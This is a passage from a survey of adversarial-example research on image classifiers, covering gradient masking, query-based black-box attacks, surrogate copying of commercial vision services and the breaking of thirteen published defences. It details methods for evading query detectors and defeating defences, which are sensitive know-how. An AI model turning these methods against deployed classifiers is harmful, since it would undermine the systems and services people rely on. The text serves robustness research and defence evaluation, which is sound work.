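Most of the broken defences had shown at least one of these signs. A transfer attack beat the white-box attack on thermometer encoding and on the corrected version of activation pruning. In the original tests of Defense-GAN, an attack with no limit on ℓ2 distance fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time.

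*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* gives an early example of the same pattern in single-step adversarial training on MNIST. When the training budget was 0.15 and the attack budget was 0.3, direct single-step attacks succeeded on 10% of images, while transferred attacks succeeded on 39%. When both budgets were 0.3, both attacks succeeded on about 1%. The network trained at 0.15 had learned to defeat the single-step attack close to each image, which the paper counts as gradient masking.

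### Ballot readers without any defence

Gradient masking can occur in classifiers that have no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to detect filled-in bubbles in 40 by 50 pixel scans of paper ballots. Real vote-counting machines do not use these models, but voluntary US guidelines call for vendors to publish how their machines classify marks, so a white-box attacker is realistic. Standard gradient attacks gave strange results on the convolutional networks. When one of them, ResNet-20, was trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, the attack's first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 test images.

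The cause was the same rounding as in defensive distillation. The task is easy, so the networks become extremely confident. For one image the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which puts the second probability at about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The software rounds this to zero, so the prediction matches the correct answer exactly and the gradient disappears. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 kept a usable gradient.

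Mahmood and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the difference between the two logits, which bypasses the softmax. Both attacks in the table use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The second network's training data also included artificial marks close to the border between blank and filled.

| ℓ∞ budget | Clear marks, usual loss | Clear marks, logit difference | Borderline marks added, usual loss | Borderline marks added, logit difference |
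|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

With the usual loss, both networks kept high accuracy at a budget of 255/255, which lets an attacker turn any image into any other. The second network's accuracy even rose as the budget grew, from 16.8% to 64.7%. Against the first network, a single-step attack also beat iterative ones, which is another sign that the defence misleads gradient attacks. At 64/255, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 50%, while three iterative attacks with the same loss left it at 100%.

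A warning sign means that the attack is failing and its accuracy figure is worthless as evidence, but the figure may still be close to the truth. The first network's gradients were useless, for example, yet the repaired attack still left it with 100% accuracy at 8/255.

Mahmood and colleagues printed the altered bubbles, scanned them again, and had to clean the scans with a denoising network before classification. Their attacks were transfer attacks, because they used only the classifier's weights and took no account of the printer, the scanner or the denoiser. For blank bubbles altered to count as marks, the VGG-16 network's accuracy at 16/255 was 0% on the digital images and 100% on the printed ones. ResNet-20's accuracy on printed bubbles fell from 98.4% at 8/255 to 96.2% at 16/255, then rose to 99.6% at 32/255. These results show that printing protects against this attacker, but the rise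 at 32/255 suggests that an attack designed for the whole process would do better. Mahmood and colleagues leave that attack for future work.

### When no sign appears

All five signs compare one attack with another, or with itself at a different setting. An attack that finds 60% of the adversarial examples at a budget of 8/255, 80% at 16/255 and all of them without a limit shows none of the signs if the evaluator's other attacks do no better. It still misses 40% of the adversarial examples at 8/255, so the robust accuracy measured there is far too high. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not cover every case.

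Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran these checks on a range of CIFAR-10 models and found examples. One network had no defence except a limit on the size of its weight updates during training. PGD reduced its accuracy to 11.5% at 8/255, 4% at 16/255 and 0% with no perturbation limit, and was much stronger than both the single-step attack and SPSA, the gradient-free attack. These checks showed nothing wrong, but the AutoAttack suite reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 0%. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack was larger for Feature Scatter, a published form of adversarial training. PGD left 67.5% accuracy and SPSA left 67%, so the two seemed to agree, and PGD with no perturbation limit reached 0%, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39%.

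Gomes suggests a further sign of gradient masking, a large drop in accuracy from the single-step attack to the strongest one available. Feature Scatter's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 39%, but an evaluator needs the strong attack to measure this drop. He also calls the checklist crude because most of its tests give a yes or no and don't measure the extent of the masking. He proposes a measure that takes less computation, the cosine similarity between the single-step perturbation and the one from PGD, which is near 1 when the first gradient already points the right way. It was 0.72 for a network trained on PGD examples and 0.48 for Feature Scatter. An ordinary undefended network scored 0.06, although PGD fooled it on every image, so a low value alone does not show that PGD is failing.

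## Attacks that see only the classifier's answers

SPSA, the gradient-free attack in several of the comparisons above, needs only the target's outputs. The attacker submits an image and uses the answer to choose the next one. Each answer reflects the effects of the preprocessor, the detector and any random step, so the attacker is optimising against the whole defended system. The attack doesn't need a surrogate, which might not match the target, and it can be run even when part of the defence has no derivative. However, a query gives the attacker less information than a gradient computation. For a CIFAR-10 image, one gradient computation gives 3,072 numbers, while one query gives ten scores or a single label.

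A score-based attacker sees the classifier's scores and can tell that a small change to the image has cut the true class's lead from 3.1 to 3.0, even though the label is the same. A decision-based attacker sees only the label, which almost no small change affects.

### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is a general optimisation method from 1992 that Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack on defended classifiers. The attack lowers *J*, the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. *J* is negative when the classifier is wrong.

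1. Draw *n* random vectors *v*, each with an entry of +1 or −1 for every colour value.
2. For each vector, query two images, *x* + δ*v* and *x* − δ*v*.
3. Turn the difference between the two answers into an estimate of the gradient:

$$g_i = \frac{J(x+\delta v_i) - J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\; v_i$$

4. Average the *n* estimates and move the image a small step against the average.
5. Pull the image back into the perturbation budget and start again.

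It may seem odd that one random direction can inform the attacker about every colour value at once. Suppose *J* is a weighted sum with weights *w*. The fraction then equals the sum of all the *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, and entry *k* of the estimate is

$$w_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j v_j v_k$$

Each product *v*ⱼ*v*ₖ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the sum averages out over many draws and leaves *w*ₖ, the true gradient. If all *D* weights have the same size, the remaining noise is about √(*D*/*n*) times that size. With 8,192 vectors, the noise is 0.6 times the weight size for a CIFAR-10 picture but 4.3 times for a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture, where the estimated sign of a given weight is right only about 59% of the time. Large images therefore need far more queries for an equally accurate estimate.

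The rounded classifier from the previous section, with the score 4*a* − 3*b* + 2*c* + *d* − 1, shows why missing gradients matter less here. Its gradient at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is zero. With δ = 0.1 and *v* = (+1, −1, +1, +1), the two queries score 2 and 0, and the estimate is (10, −10, 10, 10). Averaged over all 16 possible sign vectors, the estimate is exactly (4, −3, 2, 1), the gradient of the classifier without rounding. With δ = 0.01, rounding erases both changes and the estimate is zero, so the probes have to be larger than the steps in the defence.

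PixelDefend, whose gradient vanishes over a long search, was a harder case. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy at 8/255 against single-step perturbations computed on the undefended network, and 10% when they ran SPSA on the whole system. Unlike BPDA, SPSA does not need a differentiable approximation of the search. But the defence is so slow that they could test only 100 images instead of their usual 1,000, and they suspect that an attack using more computation would find further adversarial examples.

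### The check on adversarial training

The same attack can test whether high accuracy under PGD comes from gradient masking. Uesato and colleagues used it this way in the comparison described earlier, where an adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Only SPSA succeeded on 0.2% of the images, or two in a sample of 1,000, and counting these as broken lowers the accuracy from 47% to 46.8%.

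The agreement is informative because the two attacks use different information. PGD follows the slope at a single point, which a masked network can make flat or misleading. SPSA compares answers a finite distance apart, so it can detect a downward trend that the local slope hides. If masking had caused the 47%, SPSA should have broken many of the images that PGD missed, as it did with PixelDefend and JPEG compression. Uesato and colleagues also found that the two attacks reached similar final values of *J* on almost every image, so PGD was not narrowly missing adversarial examples that SPSA found.

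Two attacks can still both fail against the same defense, as PGD and SPSA did against Feature Scatter. Both lower their objective in small local steps, so a loss surface that is misleading over larger distances can defeat them.

### Random search with squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispense with gradient estimates altogether. For an ℓ∞ budget their attack, which later became one of the four in AutoAttack, runs as follows:

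1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and reset each colour's shift inside it to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the new image. Keep the change if it reduces the true class's lead and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the attack goes on.

The attack keeps every colour value at the edge of the perturbation budget throughout, except values near black or white, because successful perturbations usually lie at that edge. It changes pixels in squares, which suit convolutional networks because their first layer scans the image in small square patches. On an undefended ResNet-50, scattering the same number of changed pixels at random instead of grouping them in squares raised the average number of queries from 73 to 339.

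The attack fooled this network on every test image with a budget of 0.05 (just under 13/255) and at most 10,000 queries. On VGG-16, another undefended network, the median number of queries was one, so the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

Square Attack also works on networks that are hard to attack with PGD. One example is a network trained on MNIST with clean logit pairing, a method that pushes the logits of different images together. At a budget of 0.3, a single run of PGD left this network with 62.4% accuracy, PGD with 10,000 random restarts left 4.1%, and one run of Square Attack left 6.1%. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, while the best published white-box attack reduced it only to 93.33%.

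Some query attacks would have missed these weaknesses. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ changes, but under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, where gradient masking hampers PGD.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | Scores | 94.9% |
| SimBA | Scores | 75.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | Weights | 36.0% |
| Bandits | Scores | 32.4% |
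| Square Attack | Scores | 2.4% |

SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which under this budget is 2.5/√784, or about 0.09. The network had learned to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, so SignHunter searched where the network was strongest. An evaluator who used only SignHunter would have overstated robustness by more than 92 points.

### When only the label comes back

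SPSA fails on labels alone, because its two queries nearly always return the same label and the difference is zero. A decision-based attacker has to work where the label changes. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, start from the far side of the boundary. Their Boundary Attack begins with an image of random noise that the classifier already gets "wrong" and walks it towards the original photograph:

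1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
2. If the image is still misclassified, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the result if it is still misclassified, and go back to the first step otherwise.

The attack adjusts its own step sizes. When the steps are short enough for the boundary to look flat, about half of the sideways moves should leave the image misclassified, so a much lower share means the steps are too long. On undefended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the attack found smaller perturbations than a C&W attack with default settings, but on MNIST its perturbations were larger. Brendel and colleagues also used it to defeat defensive distillation.

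Later attacks use fewer queries. Many of them search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, and compare two directions by using a series of queries to locate the boundary along each. *ADBA* (2024) compares them without locating the boundary exactly. It tries both directions at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better.

### Copying a commercial classifier

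An attacker can also use queries to build a surrogate. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes how to do this with labels alone. The attacker collects about 100 suitable images, queries the target for their labels and trains a small network on them. Next, the attacker shifts each image slightly in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest, and queries the target for labels on the shifted images too. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds bring it to 6,400 images. The attacker then computes single-step perturbations on the surrogate and submits the perturbed images to the target.

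The three targets were handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which let customers train a classifier but not inspect it.

| Service | Queries | Error on unaltered digits | Error on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 6,400 | 5.0% | 78.7% |
| Amazon | 800 | 7.8% | 96.2% |
| Amazon, refined method | 2,000 | 7.8% | 95.8% |
| Google | 800 | 8% | 88.9% |
| Google, refined method | 2,000 | 8% | 97.7% |

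The MetaMind surrogate started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and the surrogate reached only 67% accuracy. Perturbations made with a surrogate that started from 150 MNIST test images raised MetaMind's error to 84.2%. Across the experiments, a surrogate's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well its perturbations transferred.

These were real services, but the researchers had trained the models themselves on MNIST, using their own accounts. The perturbation budget of 0.3 is also very large, and Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a multinomial logistic regression, which is little more than a set of weighted sums. The error rates show that withholding the weights gave these models almost no protection, but they are weak evidence about a company's own vision product. The researchers also tried one defence on Google's service, a rough form of adversarial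 training in which they periodically added altered digits to the training data. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of unaltered digits and every altered one.

Later attacks took on harder targets. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial classifier that Google trained on large amounts of its own data. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two commercial brand and celebrity recognition models from Clarifai. Both attacks query the product directly instead of copying it. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown the copying method to work on data as varied as CIFAR-10.

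### Nine defences against a surrogate trained on their answers

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) used the copying method on CIFAR-10 against nine recent defences, most of which their designers had tested mainly with white-box attacks. The strongest attacker had all 50,000 training images rather than 100 digits, replaced their labels with the defended system's answers, and expanded the set over four rounds. A weaker attacker used the same images with their original labels and never queried the defence.

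Both attackers then ran several white-box attacks on their surrogates. The most effective against the undefended network was MIM, which resembles PGD but carries part of each step's direction into the next. It reduced that network's accuracy to 38.4% when the surrogate had learned from the original labels and 25.9% when it had learned from the network's own answers. The table shows how much each defence changed those two figures, in percentage points. For defences with several versions, it uses the one that gained most against the querying attacker.

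| Defence | What it does | No queries | Labels queried | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer Zones | Rejects the image unless eight networks agree | +50.8 | +66.7 | −17.1 |
| The Odds are Odd | Rejects images whose logits react unusually to noise | +23.3 | +31.9 | −21.4 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms | Applies randomly chosen transformations | +6.1 | +18.4 | −17.7 |
| Feature Distillation | Applies a modified JPEG compression | +1.0 | +13.8 | −21.5 |
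| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with two networks | −2.0 | +8.4 | −4.3 |
| Distribution classifier | Classifies the spread of outputs over random resizings | +1.6 | −1.0 | −9.6 |
| Error-correcting codes | Replaces class scores with code words | −0.3 | −3.0 | −3.7 |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their mistakes | +0.1 | −11.2 | +1.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | +0.1 | −12.4 | −5.3 |

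Seven of the nine defences added less than 25 points, and four left the network worse off than no defence. The defences in the last two rows both kept about 38.5% against the attacker who never queried them, much like the undefended network, but only about 14% once the surrogate had been trained on their answers.

The two large gains need careful interpretation. Both defences can reject an image, and Mahmood and colleagues discarded rejected images when they trained the surrogate, so it could not learn the rejection rule. They leave open whether a surrogate that had learned the rule would do better. The scoring also counts a rejection as a success for the defence if somebody has altered the image and as an error if nobody has, which raises accuracy under attack and lowers it on unaltered images. Buffer Zones therefore kept 92.6% accuracy under attack but only 75.7% on unaltered images. On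 Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, the gain from The Odds are Odd was only 2.4 points.

Each of these gains is the difference between two measured accuracies, both of which may be too high by unknown amounts, so it can't serve as an upper or lower bound. The errors can be large, since the same undefended network kept 79.3% accuracy against an attacker with 1% of the training images but only 25.9% against one with all of them. Mahmood and colleagues say they do not claim to have broken any defence. Their comparison supports the narrower conclusion that most of these defences did little to stop an attacker who could train a copy of the classifier.

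They left pure query attacks out of the study because even slight randomness in the defence can stop them.

### What can make a query attack fail

Defenses with random outputs add noise to the scores that SPSA and Square Attack rely on. SPSA divides a small difference between two scores by 2δ, which magnifies the noise. With δ = 0.01, random variation of size *s* in each score becomes an error of about 71*s* in the estimate. Square Attack compares each new score with the best one so far, so one score that is too good by chance can make it reject later images that are actually better. The attacker can average repeated queries in both attacks, but halving the noise takes four times as many. The randomness means that adversarial examples take more queries to find, but it doesn't necessarily remove any of them.

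Djilani and colleagues review several defences built on this idea. Some add noise to the image or to the network's hidden layers, and one alters the scores to mislead the attacker while keeping accuracy on clean images.

Resizing or compressing the input can waste an attacker's queries, just as the rounded classifier gave SPSA no signal when the probes were too small. In one study that Djilani and colleagues cite, preprocessing made query attacks seven times less effective when the attacker was unaware of it, but attacks designed for the preprocessor easily overcame the defence. Although querying the whole system removes the mismatch with a surrogate, an attack that ignores the preprocessing is still non-adaptive.

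**Detectors of suspicious queries.** Most query attacks submit thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users do not. A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for such sequences. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tests four of these defences (Blacklight, PIHA, IIoT-SDA and OSD) against six attacks that adapt to the detector. The attacker uses the detector's reactions to learn how similar two queries can be without being flagged, then spaces the queries of an ordinary attack to stay within that limit. Against each detector, at least one attack reached a 99% success rate, and changing the detectors' settings did not stop the attacks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* had already suggested that an attacker might also spread the queries over several accounts.

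Even a perfect detector of this kind would not raise true robust accuracy. It detects the search for an adversarial example but does not change the classifier, so an attacker who found such an example elsewhere needs only one query to use it.

Evaluations of score-based attacks commonly allow 10,000 queries per image. Uesato and colleagues allowed SPSA up to 8,192 pairs of queries per step for up to 100 steps, or about 1.6 million queries, although many of their attacks finished within ten steps. They also tested smaller query allowances on an undefended ResNet-50 with 75% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs. The perturbation budget was 2/255, and each attack could take up to 300 steps. ZOO, the second attack in the table, estimates the gradient one colour value at a time, and they ran it without the shortcuts its designers use on large images.

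| Estimates per step | Accuracy left by SPSA | Accuracy left by ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 10% |

Someone who had tried only ZOO with 256 estimates would have concluded that an undefended network had 72% robust accuracy, three points below its ordinary accuracy. A query attack that succeeds within the stated perturbation budget refutes a robustness claim as firmly as a white-box attack does. If it fails, as recent query attacks mostly do against the adversarially trained ImageNet models that Djilani and colleagues tested, the classifier may be robust or the attacker may have run out of queries. Raising the query budget until accuracy stops falling makes the second explanation less likely, but it does not help with an attack like SignHunter, which was searching in the wrong place.

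## Thirteen defences broken after their authors had tried adaptive attacks

When an attack searches in the wrong place, the usual remedy is to adapt it to the defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether defences tested this way were robust, they chose thirteen from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, the leading ones in machine learning, and attacked each under the threat model its designers had claimed. Ten gave almost no protection, and the other three were much less robust than claimed.

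The new attacks used only known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed why the original attack might have failed, and built a replacement as close as possible to plain gradient descent. Percentages in the table are accuracy under attack unless otherwise noted.

| Defence | Idea | Test | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
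| The Odds are Odd | Rejects or relabels images whose logits react unusually to noise | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.0% | 0% |
| Generative classifiers | Scores each class with encoder-decoder networks and rejects odd scores | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Attacks failed even at large budgets | 1% |
| Robust sparse Fourier transform | Keeps only the strongest frequency components of the image | Number of changed pixels | No adaptive attack | Median of 14.8 pixels, against 15 with no defence |
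| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to hit a fixed target vector for each class | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | More robust than ordinary training | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Lets many two-way classifiers vote | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to disagree in their mistakes | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Lets three networks of different numerical precision vote | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 13.5%, at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% |
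| Temporal dependency | Compares the transcript of half a recording with half of the full transcript | Speech | Some attacks failed even with no limit | 100% success for the attacker |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with random others and averages the outputs | CIFAR-10 | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Higher, under BPDA alone | 15% |
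| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Adds one robust detector per class | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30%, or 55% with the detectors alone | 11%, or 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Checks the effect of noise and the distance to the nearest other label | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Held against a four-part adaptive loss | Under 1%, with no attack detected |

The table's two figures for EMPIR come from different budgets. The new attack had less than a third of the original budget, so the defence did worse than the drop from 13.5% to 1.5% suggests. Temporal dependency protects speech recognition rather than image classification. Three of the papers never tried an adaptive attack, according to Carlini's (2020) own account of the project, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* The conference paper finds no explicit adaptive analysis for the sparse Fourier transform, error-correcting codes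 or EMPIR. The other ten are more interesting because their designers had followed the advice, or had at least considered what it required.

### k-Winners-Take-All

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) propose a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated", an unusually frank description of gradient masking.

The defence makes a small change to the network by replacing ReLU layers, which pass on every positive value, with k-Winners-Take-All layers, which pass on their *k* largest values and set the rest to zero. If two neurons output 5.01 and 5.00 and the next layer subtracts the second from the first, the result with ReLU is 0.01. A tiny change to the image that swaps the two outputs changes the result to −0.01. With *k* = 1, only the larger output gets through, so the same change to the image moves the result from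 5.01 to −5.01. The gradient at the original image describes how the 5.01 varies but does not reflect the nearby jump.

Xiao and colleagues proved that such jumps lie densely around every input if the layers are wide enough. They explained that training still works because the jumps are sparse when the weights vary instead of the image. They had read the 2018 work on obfuscated gradients, but argued that BPDA could not help an attacker here because they knew of no smooth substitute for a k-Winners-Take-All network, and the error of any substitute would build up from layer to layer.

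Their evaluation looked careful. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, an adversarially trained network with the new layers kept 51.4% accuracy under PGD and 50.7% under MIM, the strongest attack they tried. It kept 73.4% under perturbations transferred from a VGG19 surrogate. The same network with ReLU kept 43.6% under its strongest attack. They also checked whether any black-box attack beat a white-box one, which would have been a warning sign. None did, even when the surrogate was an independently trained copy of the target.

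Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope of the loss over a neighbourhood of the image, much as SPSA does, instead of using the gradient at the image itself. At each of 100 PGD steps, they made 20,000 small random changes to the current image and calculated the direction from the resulting differences in loss. Averaging largely cancels the jumps in the loss and leaves its overall slope. The idea comes from EOT, which is used against randomised defences. This defence contains nothing random, but the network behaves as if it did because neighbouring images give very different outputs. The attack reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

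This takes about two million evaluations of the network per image, roughly as many as Uesato and colleagues allowed SPSA. It doesn't use the weights, so anyone who could query the scores often enough could run it. The argument about BPDA may well have been correct, but it ruled out only one way of getting a useful direction, and the attackers used another.

Mahmood and colleagues studied this defence because Xiao and colleagues had reported that it also helped against transfer attacks. If real, that advantage would have made it the first case of gradient masking that stopped attackers both with and without access to the model. Without adversarial training, the defended network kept 62.6% accuracy on perturbations transferred from VGG19, while the ReLU network kept 18.9%. Mahmood and colleagues describe that transfer test as weak and non-adaptive. Their own attack, which used a surrogate trained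 on the defended network's outputs, lowered its accuracy much further.

### The Odds are Odd

The second case is a detector. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, noticed that typical adversarial examples are fragile. Around such an image, random noise tends to push the classifier back towards the true label. Their test measures that push. For an image *x* that the classifier labels *y*, and any other class *z*, they add noise η and compute how much *z* gains on *y*:

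$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big]$$

where *f* stands for the logits. They average this over many draws of noise, subtract the mean for natural images of class *y*, and divide by their standard deviation. If any class gains too much, the image counts as manipulated, and the gaining class is a good guess at the true label.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that the classifier's logits are 10 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", and that adding noise changes them to 8 and 7.5. "Dog" has gained 2.5 relative to "cat". If the average gain in natural cat photographs is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, this image's gain is 4.6 standard deviations above average.

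Against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the statistical test caught 99.1% of adversarial examples and raised false alarms on 0.2% of clean images. With the corrected labels, accuracy under attack was 92.7%. Roth and colleagues then designed an attack that took the test into account. It averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the image would keep its wrong label when noise was added. The test still caught 71.4% of these adversarial examples, with 4.5% false alarms, and accuracy under attack was 56.0%. They had also tried computing gradients through the test, but found that averaging worked better.

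They took the averaging from Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector, and said that this earlier work had established it as the best strategy against randomised defences. But the main obstacle was the detector's comparison between an image's reaction to noise and the reaction of natural images. An attack that only makes the wrong label survive the noise won't necessarily produce a natural-looking reaction. Tramèr and colleagues observe that images from standard attacks tend to react either too strongly or too weakly. C&W examples are more sensitive to noise than clean images, and PGD examples can be less sensitive.

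Their replacement is feature matching. The attacker picks a natural image *x*\* from another class and solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x')-z(x^*)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where *z* is now the whole vector of logits. One can match any inner layer in the same way. The appeal of the method is that the attacker need not model the detector at all. If a detector reads only certain features, and an altered dog has exactly the features of a real cat, then the detector must accept the altered dog or reject the real cat. Here the match is incomplete, since the detector also reads the logits of noisy copies, and two images with equal logits can react differently to noise. Matching the clean logits brought accuracy down to 17%. Matching them on average under noise brought it to 0%.

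Another group had already broken this detector, and their experiment isolates the fault more cleanly. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, ran three attacks on a ResNet-56 at the same budget of 8/255. The first ignored the detector and the second averaged over noise as Roth and colleagues had done. The third matched the average logits of natural images in the target class, both clean and noisy. The table gives the share of adversarial examples the test caught when it was set to 1% false alarms, for four strengths of the detector's noise. (Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so a strength of 10 swamps the picture.)

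| Noise strength | Attack ignores the detector | Attack averages over noise | Attack matches natural logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 77.6% | 0.0% |

The middle column is the misleading one. The borrowed attack works nearly as well as the right one at strength 0.1, but at strength 10 it makes the detector appear to catch more than three quarters of attacks by an informed opponent.

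Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on logits from their own attack, and it caught 62.7% of that attack's examples at a 5% false-alarm rate. An attack on the classifier and the new detector together reduced this to 1.7%. They repeated the training against each new attack, and the final detector caught 2.9%. They concluded that logit statistics cannot separate adversarial from natural images. Their experiments support this for the networks they trained but don't prove it.

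### Asymmetrical adversarial training

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) complained in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* that detectors work only when the attacker doesn't know about them. They designed their own method to withstand an attacker who does. It has a base classifier *f* and one detector *h*ᵢ for each class. If *f* labels an image "cat", the system rejects the image unless the cat detector scores it above a threshold. Adversarial training teaches the cat detector to give low scores to perturbed images of anything other than a cat.

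This design has no obvious gradient masking, and the designers' attack tried to fool the classifier and all the detectors together. That made the attack harder than necessary, because an attacker who wants a dog accepted as a cat has to fool only one of the detectors, the one for cats.

A made-up case with a threshold of zero shows what the extra demand costs. Two altered versions of the dog photograph both get the label "cat" from the classifier:

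| | Cat detector | Truck detector | Ship detector | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Rejected |
| Version B | 1 | −3 | −3 | −5 | Accepted as a cat |

An attack that maximises the sum selects version A, which fails, over version B, which succeeds. More steps or restarts would only produce versions of A with a higher sum.

Tramèr and colleagues ran a separate attack for each wrong class *t*, raising the classifier's score for *t* and the score of detector *t* while ignoring the other detectors. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so this makes nine attacks per image, and only one has to succeed. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Yin and colleagues also had a version that drops the base classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below what standard adversarial training achieves.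 This version keeps quite a lot of robustness, presumably because each detector was adversarially trained.

### The recurring faults

Tramèr and colleagues call the wrong loss in this last case inconsistent. A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Much of the earlier work had dealt with losses that are hard to maximise, such as the flat ones produced by defensive distillation. Inconsistency is a separate problem, and they consider it a deeper one, because even a perfect optimiser would return the wrong image.

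Even in a plain classifier with three classes, the usual cross-entropy loss can be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one. This loss is minus the logarithm of the true label's probability. Suppose the attacker can reach two altered images of a cat. The first gets probabilities of 0.40 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.30 for "truck", so it is still classified as a cat, with a loss of 0.92. The second gets 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog", so it is misclassified, but its loss is only 0.80. The logit difference that SPSA uses doesn't have this problem, because its sign changes exactly when the predicted label does.

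Attacks on an undefended network usually give similar results with either of the two losses. The results differ more against detectors and voting schemes, because success then depends on several conditions that the loss has to combine into a single number.

Some of the original adaptive attacks were weak because they left out a component of the defence. ME-Net deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image. Its original evaluation used BPDA to get past the reconstruction but did not average over the random deletions. Adding that averaging, with EOT, reduced accuracy to 15%. Mixup inference averages the classifier's outputs over blends of the image with random other images. Its original adaptive attack averaged several finished adversarial examples from non-adaptive attacks, and it did no better than those attacks because it left the blending out of the gradient computation. When Tramèr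 and colleagues included the blending, accuracy fell from 57% to 43.9%.

An attack can also omit the loss that the defence was trained with. The Max-Mahalanobis network assigns an image to the class whose target vector is nearest to the network's output. An attack that uses softmax cross-entropy therefore optimises a quantity that training did not make meaningful. An attack that used the distance to the target vectors as its loss reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

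**Adding terms that the attack does not need.** The generative classifier runs an image through several random encoder-decoder models, combines four loss terms into a score for each class, and rejects images with unusual scores. Its designers attacked all of these parts at once and failed even with very large perturbations, which is a sign of a broken attack. Only one of the four terms influenced the scores much. An attack on that term, with feature matching to get past the rejection step, reduced accuracy to 1%.

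"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" also evaluated its defence with an overcomplicated attack. The defence relies on natural images having two properties together: noise does not change their label, but a deliberate attack can change it with a small step. Adversarial examples usually lack one of these properties. The designers' attack combined four weighted losses, two of them non-differentiable and handled with BPDA. They used BPDA early, though Tramèr and colleagues consider it a last resort. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence without a combined loss. They made an adversarial example with very high confidence, which withstands noise but lies too far from the boundary, and then moved it in a straight line towards the original image until it was near the boundary.

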